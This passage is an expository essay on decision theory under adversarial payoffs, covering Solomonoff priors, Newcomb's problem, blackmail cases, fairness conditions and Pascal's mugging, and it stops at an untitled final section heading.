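# Pathological mugging and anti-Occamian priors: how payoffs set by others can exploit a decision procedure

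## Decision procedures, priors and payoffs set by others

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring. In most textbook problems, the outcome depends on something with no aims of its own, such as the weather or the risk of a house fire. In a smaller group of problems, another agent knows how the first one tends to choose and sets the payoffs accordingly. An adversarial payoff is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to how an agent chooses, in order to steer or defeat the choice. Such a payoff can make a sensible way of choosing do worse than a silly one.

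Suppose a powerful being can read people's habits and promises a fortune to anyone who habitually leaves their umbrella at home when it will probably rain. Leaving it at home on such days is a minor mistake. Whether an agent should adopt the habit anyway depends on how much harm the habit does, how large the fortune is, and how likely it is that the being exists and pays. It also depends on whether the agent can have the habit when the being checks and drop it the rest of the time.

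### The cost of a bad habit

The usual way to cost a choice is to work out its expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given that act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is one unit less.

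The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker still ranks them the same way, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 4.4, and the advice flips. Anyone who can alter the size of a payoff can therefore alter the choice. (Utility is also not the same thing as money. In an example from the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which crazy88 co-wrote, a penniless person puts $1 million at 1,000 units and $3 million at only 1,500. A sure million then beats an even chance of three, by 1,000 to 750, although the gamble is worth more in dollars.)

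Understanding the being's offer requires distinguishing acts, policies and decision procedures. An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might meet. A decision procedure is a rule, such as "maximise expected utility", that takes the agent's beliefs and values and returns a choice. With the original utilities, maximising expected utility produces a policy of taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half.

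The being offers the walker a fortune for adopting a different policy. Say the walker expects to take 10,000 walks when the chance of rain is 60 percent, and values the fortune at 1,000,000 units. The walker would lose 10,000 units over a lifetime by following the new policy, so adopting it is worthwhile if the walker gives the offer more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine. The decision then depends on where that probability comes from.

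### Priors and the length of programs

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence, and revises them by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the rival hypotheses, H included. A hypothesis gains ground to the extent that it made the evidence more probable than its rivals did.

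Suppose the walker initially gives the being's claim a one-in-a-million chance, and thinks the only alternative is a fraud who guesses. The being offers to prove itself by predicting which of two equally tempting things the walker will pick. A genuine predictor would certainly get ten in a row right, while a guesser would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so ten correct predictions raise the probability of the claim to roughly one in a thousand. It takes fourteen to get past 1 percent. But a fraud with a good trick would also get all fourteen right, so the demonstration is much weaker evidence if the walker takes that possibility seriously. One commenter on *Don't be pathologically mugged*, the August 2009 post on the group blog LessWrong that gave pathological mugging its name, thought we should start by assuming that any supposed perfect predictor is a human trying to fool us. On that view, it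 takes an extraordinary amount of evidence to weaken the assumption even a little.

Evidence cannot supply an agent's initial beliefs, though. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace today's beliefs to yesterday's, and so on back to a first day, when the agent has to start somewhere. The natural first try is to give every hypothesis equal probability. This works well enough for an urn that holds either all black balls or all white ones, but it fails for an infinite list of hypotheses, because the equal probabilities would all have to be zero.

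In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a different starting point, which favours simple hypotheses and measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. A one-line loop can print a number made of one thousand 9s, whereas a program that prints a random thousand-digit number has to contain more or less the whole number. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, named after Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer.

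In Solomonoff's prior, usually known as the universal prior, each program that could generate the agent's observations has weight

2^(−length in bits)

A program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has half that. This is the chance of producing that particular program by tossing a coin for each bit. Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the weight by counting. They treat all bit strings of some great length ℓ as equally likely programs. Of these, 2^(ℓ−L) begin with the given L-bit program and continue with padding that doesn't affect the output, so together they make up 2^(ℓ−L) × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^(−L) of the total. Treating the long strings as equally likely therefore favors short programs.

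To predict what comes next, the agent discards every program whose output conflicts with what it has seen and uses the weights of the rest. A real agent can only approximate this calculation. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, since for any string, however complex, someone could design a universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter treat this as a nuisance that arises only on contrived machines and assume a "natural" one, though they grant that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

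The universal prior is Occamian, meaning that it gives simpler hypotheses more probability. Suppose that the shortest program for the walker's world with the umbrella-hating being in it is 30 bits longer than the shortest program for the same world without it. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, but comparing just those two programs, the being starts out about a billion times less probable than its absence. The fortune would then have to be worth more than 10 trillion units to justify the walker's habit. An anti-Occamian prior gives more complex hypotheses more probability, which it can do only over a limited range. Under such a prior, the being might start out more probable than its absence.

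### Newcomb's problem

The being in the umbrella story needs both money and knowledge of people's habits. The effect of such knowledge on a choice is clearest in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

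| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act, so the act counts as evidence about what the predictor did. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate this for a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking two is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With these payoffs, and counting a dollar as a unit of utility, taking one box is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

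Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and choosing now cannot change what someone put in a box yesterday. If the million is there with probability x, taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is. The reasoning looks less perverse in another case of Nozick's, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. Stu's disease is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming one would be evidence that he is Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose athletics instead for that reason, since his career cannot change who his father was.

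In the umbrella calculation, rain does not depend on what sort of person the walker is, so the walker can judge each outing separately. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box before the agent acts, according to what the agent *would* do, so an agent earns the million by being the sort who takes one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theorists may grant that, before the predictor arrives, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes.

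What nobody can do is hold the policy on paper and make an exception at the last minute, at least if the predictor is any good. A commenter on *Don't be pathologically mugged* compared this with insurance: one cannot decide against buying a policy and then make an exception for the year of the fire. (He had once daydreamed about a man who turns up at an insurer's office after a disaster and, on learning that the company pays only its customers, rolls his eyes and offers a month's premium.)

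### Three ways to exploit an agent

Writers on these problems often call an agent "exploitable", and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Sometimes they mean that the agent would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses for certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, someone believes both a sentence and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookie sells them a $1 bet on each, at 51 cents apiece. Exactly one bet will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02 to get back $1. Any betting odds that break the axioms of probability allow such a set of bets, and odds that obey them do not, provided one restricts the kinds of bets on offer. But an agent who is open to this loss may never suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's full article on Dutch book arguments points out that the agent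 may refuse to bet, that a bookie could reverse the bets and give the agent a sure gain, and that someone might award a prize for incoherent beliefs, which would resemble the umbrella offer but depend on beliefs instead of habits.

An agent whose probabilities obey the probability axioms can still accept an offer that is almost surely false. In Pascal's mugging, the subject of the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, the promised payoff is so large that even a tiny probability that the promise is true dominates the agent's calculation. *Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen, 2009) describes this as a deal that seems utterly worthless but that the agent will accept. The axioms don't rule this out, because the deal is good by the agent's own calculation.

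In the remaining sense, an agent is exploitable if it adopts a policy that loses in the situations it actually meets. The walker who gives up umbrellas for the sake of a being who never comes gets wet on about six in ten of those walks and ends up 10,000 units worse off. No single transaction is a swindle. The loss doesn't require a swindler, because a mistaken belief that such a being exists would do the same damage. The worry behind *Don't be pathologically mugged* is that tuning a decision procedure to win the latest exotic challenge might spoil it for ordinary use in this way.

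### What the money is for

How much an agent has to change in order to collect depends on what the other party is paying for.

The simplest thing an offered payoff can change is an act. If a neighbour offers the walker something worth 2 units to leave the umbrella at home today, leaving it is worth 6 units and taking it is worth 5, so a walker who maximises expected utility accepts. The walker's decision procedure is working correctly, and the walker can carry the umbrella again tomorrow. Wages and parking fines work the same way.

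A predictor can instead reward a policy, as in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money after the agent loses a coin toss, but would have rewarded an agent disposed to pay if the toss had gone the other way. The agent must be disposed to act as required, and this disposition may leave it worse off in situations where no predictor is present. The harm depends on how narrow the policy can be. Taking one box whenever a reliable predictor has filled the boxes does no harm on a walk in the rain, unlike the umbrella habit, which does some harm on every walk.

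Rewards can also depend on the reasoning itself. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a reliable predictor who rewards agents that follow this rule and punishes all others. "Leave the umbrella" comes before "take the umbrella", so on a sunny day an alphabetical agent and an expected utility maximiser both leave it at home, but only the alphabetical agent is rewarded. The maximiser could not earn the reward even by copying all of the other agent's choices, because it would be making them for the sake of the reward and not because of their alphabetical order.

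A defender of taking both boxes can argue that Newcomb's problem is a case of this last sort, set up to reward evidential reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* rejects the comparison on the ground that Newcomb's predictor chooses what to put in the box based on the decision she foresees, regardless of how the agent reaches it.

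## Do predictors reward irrationality? The dispute since 1978

The complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards the wrong people goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), an early statement of causal decision theory. People who take one box usually leave far richer than people who take both, but Gibbard and Harper did not count this against taking both. They concluded that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

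In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis used this moral to answer the question in his title, which one-boxers put to two-boxers as a taunt. He replied that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. The predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational, so there was no million for two-boxers to take by the time they chose. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before the choice and isn't caused by it.

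Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept the moral too. If they did, they would have to admit that a predictor could make *any* conception of rationality unprofitable, including their own, and the taunt would lose its force. He concluded, with regret, that they can consistently reject the moral.

His argument imagines that the predictor changes sides. From now on he leaves the million just when he predicts the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational, whichever that is. If it calls neither choice irrational, he never leaves the million. The agent knows all this and trusts the predictions. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, evidential decision theory favours taking one box exactly when

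P(million | one box) > P(million | both boxes) + 0.001

If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, the predictor pays people who take both, so the probability on the left is near 0 and the one on the right is near 1, which makes taking both boxes rational. If taking one box is the irrational choice, the same reasoning makes that rational instead. If the two choices tie, the predictor never pays, so both probabilities are near 0 and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, which means they don't tie. So the predictor cannot do what he has announced. A convincing promise of a large reward for a choice makes that choice rational by evidential standards, so nobody can give large rewards for evidentially irrational choices except by surprise.

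A causal decision theorist has no such protection, because a prediction already made does not change what the act causes. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which one-boxers and two-boxers may go on disagreeing about whether the two-boxers' poverty proves anything. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the argument from riches leaves the dispute unresolved.

### Choosing the last option in the alphabet

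Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, denied that the predictor pays for irrationality. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he granted that a powerful being could pay only people with a certain gene, or only people who reason by picking the option that comes last in the alphabet. But Omega, his name for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, pays according to the choice it predicts. It would fill the box even for someone who takes only that box because of a superstition or a promise to their mother.

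Yudkowsky concluded that agents are free to adopt whatever reasoning gets them the money. As a test, he proposed that one may envy another person's genes or sunny temperament, but anyone who envies only that person's *choice* should make the same choice themselves.

The test was aimed at a passage by the philosopher James Joyce. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) reproduces his version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill. Irene refuses it and is rich, while Rachel accepts it and gets only the thousand. Rachel admits that she would be better off as the type who refuses, but says she wants Irene's options. Given what was already in her account, the thousand was the most she could get.

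Yudkowsky answers that Rachel differs from Irene only in a choice, and that Rachel could have chosen as Irene did. This is less decisive than it sounds, because Rachel envies Irene for having been predictable on Friday as someone who would refuse. If Rachel refuses on Monday with no million in her account, she loses $1,000 and gains nothing. One-boxers think Friday's prediction and Monday's refusal have to be evaluated together, while two-boxers think that by Monday the refusal should be evaluated on its own.

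Yudkowsky seems to be right about what the predictor rewards. Greene agrees, and reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the choice that earns the reward happens to be irrational. On that reading, their moral explains why two-boxers end up poor if two-boxing is rational, but gives no reason to think two-boxing is rational.

*Functional Decision Theory* explains when "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good excuse. The alphabetical rule does badly almost everywhere, which is an independent reason to dismiss the odd case in which it wins. There are also independent reasons to doubt evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer. The simple form of the theory advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining has no effect on the lesion.

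The paper argues that one-boxing is not the same mistake, using the example of a causal decision theorist who is offered two binding commitments well in advance. She would eagerly accept a commitment to take one box, because it would get the box filled, but she would turn down a commitment to give up smoking, because it would do nothing for her health. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards, so the charge that one-boxing is irrational needs its own argument.

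### The man who ignored threats

In a LessWrong post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell (2010) objected to inferring what is reasonable from who gets rich. A demon might scan people's brains and torture everyone who exceeds some minimal standard of rationality. People would then be better off below the standard, but that wouldn't make their reasoning any better. Chappell also thought that Yudkowsky had misdescribed Rachel, who doesn't envy Irene's choice at all. Ideally, Rachel would have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her, then surprise everyone by taking the thousand as well.

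Commenters replied that the demon is irrelevant because it punishes a way of thinking regardless of what the thinker does, whereas the theories being developed on LessWrong were meant for situations in which outcomes depend on what the agent would do. One commenter added that a rule of always jumping off the nearest cliff will also win in some narrow circumstances, but not on average.

These replies deal with the demon but not with the other case in the post, which Chappell adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Everyone can see that Tom carries out his threats at any cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats at any cost. Everyone can see this too, so Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him again. Joe ignores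 the threat and the bomb goes off. Chappell concludes that Joe was wise to acquire the disposition but disastrously foolish to act on it.

Tom responds to what Joe would do, not to how Joe thinks, so distinguishing a choice from a method of choosing doesn't help here. Another commenter suggested that Joe really needs Tom to *believe* that Joe ignores threats, which ordinary game theory can handle. But as the other party's predictions get better, it becomes harder to pass for someone who ignores threats without being one.

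*Functional Decision Theory* accepts the uncomfortable conclusion. In its mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it, and once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Victims who would pay therefore get blackmailed and lose $1,000. Victims who would refuse lose the million, but only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If she wrongly expects payment with probability e, refusing costs

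e × $1,000,000

on average. With e at 0.0009 this comes to $900, so the paper recommends refusing, even to a victim who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has slipped up. If e is above 0.001, paying is better. (The paper's own example of an error rate at which the victim should pay is 0.011 percent, which looks like a slip for 0.11.)

By this calculation, Joe was right to ignore the threat if Tom's glitches are rare enough. Chappell could accept the calculation and still object that a victim who has received the letter loses $999,000 by refusing. The calculation averages over every situation the victim might have been in, while Chappell is asking about the victim's actual situation. The paper concedes that its advice is odd, but maintains that agents who follow it tend to end up richer.

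### A fine for any procedure

For any decision procedure D, however good, it is easy to construct a case in which agents who use it lose money. Suppose a payer reads each agent's procedure in advance, then offers the agent a choice of two envelopes, each containing $100. The payer also fines agents who run D $1,000. They lose $900 overall whichever envelope they take, while everyone else gains $100.

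This doesn't contradict Lewis's proof. Lewis showed that nobody can openly reward the choice that evidential decision theory rejects, because the offer changes which choice the theory rejects. The fine for running D is the same whichever envelope is chosen, so it gives no reason to prefer either. An evidential decision theorist can therefore know about the fine, choose between the envelopes without error and still have to pay it.

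With enough warning, an agent could stop running D before the payer checks. An agent who was certain of the fine and maximised expected utility would pay almost $1,000 for a pill, like Joe's, that replaced D with another procedure. If the payer then fined the replacement, the agent would have wasted the money spent on the pill. The warning also has to be credible, as it did with the umbrella-hating being.

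Since the recipe defeats every procedure, it cannot show that one is better than another. *Functional Decision Theory* grants that no decision theory is safe from agents who set payoffs this way. Even without such agents, a single defeat may not mean much. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, holds that for almost any two theories, we can devise cases in which one does better on average than the other. His example is a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

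### Fair problems

As a remedy, *Functional Decision Theory* proposes comparing theories only on "fair" problems. It informally defines a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This excludes the fine for running D, which gives different outcomes to agents who take the same envelope.

Besides fines on reasoning, the words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude payoffs for behaviour in other dilemmas. If a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the offer is unfair by this definition because it rewards predicted behaviour in a different problem. No-mega, an imagined predictor that pays those who would refuse Omega, is also unfair if the refusal belongs to a separate dilemma. Newcomb's problem itself counts as fair.

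The definition admits many punishing problems, as intended. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two, both involving an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and an honest researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code.

In evidential blackmail, an agent assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The letter explains this rule. An evidential reasoner pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent one. An agent disposed to pay gets the letter 99.6 percent of the time and loses $100.2 million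 on average, including losses from the rare scandals. An agent disposed to refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal and loses $0.6 million on average.

An agent who follows causal decision theory refuses to pay in that case but does badly in counterfactual blackmail, an earlier version of mechanical blackmail. A researcher has a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost both parties at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is loose, the causal agent pays because $100 million is the smaller loss, which makes the agent worth threatening. Soares and Fallenstein count both losses as defects of the theories, since the agents could have avoided them by being disposed to act differently.

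A footnote to *Functional Decision Theory* gives a harder case for the definition. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows that theory, and punishes anybody who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on the action, so the game seems to satisfy the definition. Yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win.

The same trick works against any deterministic procedure D. A predictor runs a copy of D on a choice between two envelopes and puts $100 in the one that the copy doesn't take. Agents who run D will always find their envelope empty, while an agent who reasons differently may get the money. So the fine for running D can be recast as a penalty on an act, and the condition that was supposed to exclude the fine no longer does.

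The footnote calls the game intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggests comparing her result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in a game against a copy of *Carl*. But it doesn't give a general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, or show that a counterpart always exists.

So we have to rely on intuition to decide which problems count, and causal decision theorists have different intuitions. They consider a contest fair when everyone faces the same options. Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) imagines a dinner at which decision theorists who have endorsed causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for their theory. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, most one-boxers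 choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000.

On this view, the definition of fairness favours the theory it was written to support, because it counts the contents of the box as a result of the agent's behaviour, which two-boxers deny. A one-boxer can answer that the dinner host responds to the guests' past opinions and not to what they are about to order, so by the definition the dinner is unfair and Newcomb's problem is fair. The difference is real, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the contents of the box are no more up to the agent than the menu is up to the guests. Adam Elga's *Newcomb University* notes a similar impasse over which outcomes are "available". Causal decision theorists can say that a badly placed agent took the best outcome available to her, and their opponents can define availability in a way that blocks this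 defence.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene tries to strengthen the appeal to success by treating decision problems as controlled experiments. To test a drug, a pharmacist varies the treatment and holds other influences constant. In Newcomb's problem, one can vary the act and hold the prediction constant, in which case taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Or one can vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond, in which case agents whose theories recommend one box tend to get $1,000,000 and the rest tend to get $1,000. In Greene's view, two-boxers and one-boxers are running different experiments, and both interpret their results correctly.

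Greene prefers to vary the theory, so his approach is "success-first". He argues that among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best are plausibly the most rational. False beliefs and bad luck hold people back, and it would be odd if rationality did too. A committed two-boxer can reply that rationality sometimes is a handicap. Greene thinks two-boxers who believe this should say so and not blame the predictor.

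Evidential decision theory's success has to generalise, though, and it doesn't. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist who can see the million has no reason to leave the thousand, and takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so evidential decision theorists end up as poor as causal ones. In the smoking case, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking wins whether one varies the act or the theory.

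Greene's experiments have three controls. The agents' beliefs must match the real chances, since nobody would expect a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have flu. The agents must have unlimited time and power to calculate. And the rewards must not essentially refer to the theory an agent uses, a condition Greene calls theory-extensionality. This excludes a demon who kills causal decision theorists, because the deaths would not be evidence about their theory, just as a drug trial would be uninformative if someone had poisoned all the patients who got the drug. The condition is close to the fairness condition of *Functional Decision Theory*. Fiona's game seems to satisfy theory-extensionality as well, since the punishment refers to Fiona's choice and not to the player's theory.

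Greene finds none of the older success-first theories satisfactory. David Gauthier's proposal, as Greene restates it, is to follow whatever plan was best at some earlier time, but it leaves that time unspecified. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent sticks to resolutions it has made, so it takes one box if it had advance notice of the prediction and both if it didn't. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy it would have picked using its initial probabilities, before it had any evidence.

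Meacham's theory has a problem with those initial probabilities. Suppose the prediction is made at noon on 1 July 2017. Committing to one box causes the million to appear only if the agent commits before noon. On a causal reading of the theory, an agent with no evidence therefore has to assign a probability to it being before noon. If that probability is below about 0.001 and the predictor is nearly perfect, the agent takes both boxes. Whether the predictor can induce the agent to give up $1,000 therefore depends on a probability that no evidence supports. Greene thinks functional decision theory might avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on causation and time, but wants to see it tested.

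He suspects that no theory does best in every properly controlled problem. If so, success-first rankings depend on which problems one includes and how much weight each gets. Someone who expects to meet many predictors will rank the theories differently from someone who expects to meet none, and the controls don't determine which of them is right.

### Riches earned and riches inherited

Causal decision theorists can also accept that success matters but dispute how to measure it. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the argument as a conversation between two contestants on a game show whose predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Erica takes one box and wins a million, while Chloe takes both and wins a thousand.

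Chloe first complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She tries to equalise their opportunities by asking how each choice would do in a single long run of games, but this fails when the predictor works against the player. In one such game, the predictor leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to choose, and his predictions are 80 percent reliable. Whichever door Chloe settles on, the other looks better, so by her standard both choices are wrong. She then tries imagining that she is unpredictable, but Erica points out that from this she learns only how rich she would be in a world she doesn't expect to live in.

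She ends up with a different measure. Let R(B | A) be the average amount that choosing B would bring in the long run that an agent expects to face if it chooses A. When there are two options, the amount that A squanders is

R(not A | A) − R(A | A)

and the rational choice is the one that squanders less. Gallow applies this to the boxes, the doors and a game with envelopes. In the envelope game, envelope Y always holds $20, while X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

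| Game | Choice | Average winnings | What the other choice would have won | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Boxes | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelopes | Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Taking both boxes comes out as rational, and so does choosing either door, since the loss there is unavoidable. The envelope case is harder to accept. Chloe's view commits her to taking X, even though she knows that people who take X average $10 and people who take Y always get $20. Erica calls this silly. Chloe replies that we judge an heir's skill as an investor by the wealth his choices created, not by the size of a fortune he mostly inherited. She adds that someone who takes Y forgoes an average of $70.

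In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He uses this distinction to defend causal decision theory, then constructs a new problem in which, he argues, "why ain'cha rich?" is a sound objection to evidential decision theory.

The inheritance analogy works only if the million is an inheritance. Erica agrees with Chloe that leaving the thousand doesn't cause the million to be there. She still thinks she deserves credit for the million, because leaving the thousand is evidence of it, which in her view is enough. Chloe calls this "a whole can of worms", and they don't discuss it further.

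## Pascal's mugging and the failure of expected utility, 2007 to 2009

Unlike the predictors in these disputes, who have money to give away and a record of predicting people accurately, the stranger in Pascal's mugging has only a claim that nobody can check. In the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines the stranger demanding five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he threatens to use magic powers from outside our world, which he says is a simulation, to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

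The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents in a tower, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, and the known universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write out its digits. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

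Suppose the agent counts each life as one unit and five dollars as c units, and gives probability p to the hypothesis that the people will die unless it pays. If nothing else is at stake, paying has the higher expected utility when

p × 3↑↑↑↑3 > c

Yudkowsky agrees that p is tiny, because the threat is real only if our world is a computation running inside a much larger world and the stranger is in contact with someone there. But even if p were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by p would leave a number that is, for all practical purposes, just as large.

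Yudkowsky didn't recommend paying. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He was worried about an artificial agent that calculates expected utilities and acts on the result. A person would dismiss the stranger, but nothing in the program would lead it to reject its own calculation. He had no satisfactory solution and asked his readers for one.

### A wallet for 1,000 quadrillion days

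Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise and uses more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the amount tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger would keep such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, but Pascal answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. So far he is reasoning well, because his confidence falls as the promise grows.

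The mugger then says that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of happy days. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the promise at which he breaks even is

price ÷ probability = 1 ÷ 10^(−16) = 10^16 days

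The mugger offers a hundred times as much, 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 10^18 × 10^(−16) − 1 = 99 days, so he hands over the wallet. He has little choice because he puts no upper limit on utility, thinks 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, and neither discounts the future nor dislikes risk. Branwen adds that the mugger can repeat the offer until his victim has nothing left.

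A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that anyone known to pay will attract more muggers. This matters a great deal in ordinary blackmail, where the demand and the threatened loss are of similar size. In Pascal's mugging, however, future muggers can take at most everything the agent owns, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. The commenter also gave a better version of the objection, that giving in to false threats would interfere with answering a real one of the same size. But the agent would still have to compare two tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

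Bostrom's mugger gets his way by asking for the probability before he names the reward. Peter Baumann objected in 2009 that it is extremely implausible for the probability to be independent of the offer, and Branwen develops the objection. If Pascal waits to hear the promise, what matters is how fast his confidence shrinks as the promise grows. If it shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, a large enough promise will always win. If it shrinks in proportion or faster, a Pascal who has turned down a small promise will turn down every larger one too. (Branwen prefers proportion. Shrinking faster would let the mugger ask for a penny 2,000 times and succeed where a single request for $20, with the same total reward, would fail.)

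Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He gives the mugger only a formula, by which the chance of receiving x promised days is

1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

With this formula, no promise is worth even a millionth of a day to him. The mugger then announces that his Boss has sent 2^x colleagues, each silently promising Pascal the same x days. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 1,000 quadrillion. But 2^100 is so large that if x is 100, the colleagues' promises are still worth about 115,000 days after he discounts them for that chance. If Pascal switches to a formula with 2^x in the denominator, the mugger can describe a more generous Boss. The mugger complains that Pascal keeps changing his probabilities to save his wallet, and Pascal admits that he has no independent idea of what the formula should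 be.

### Large numbers with short descriptions

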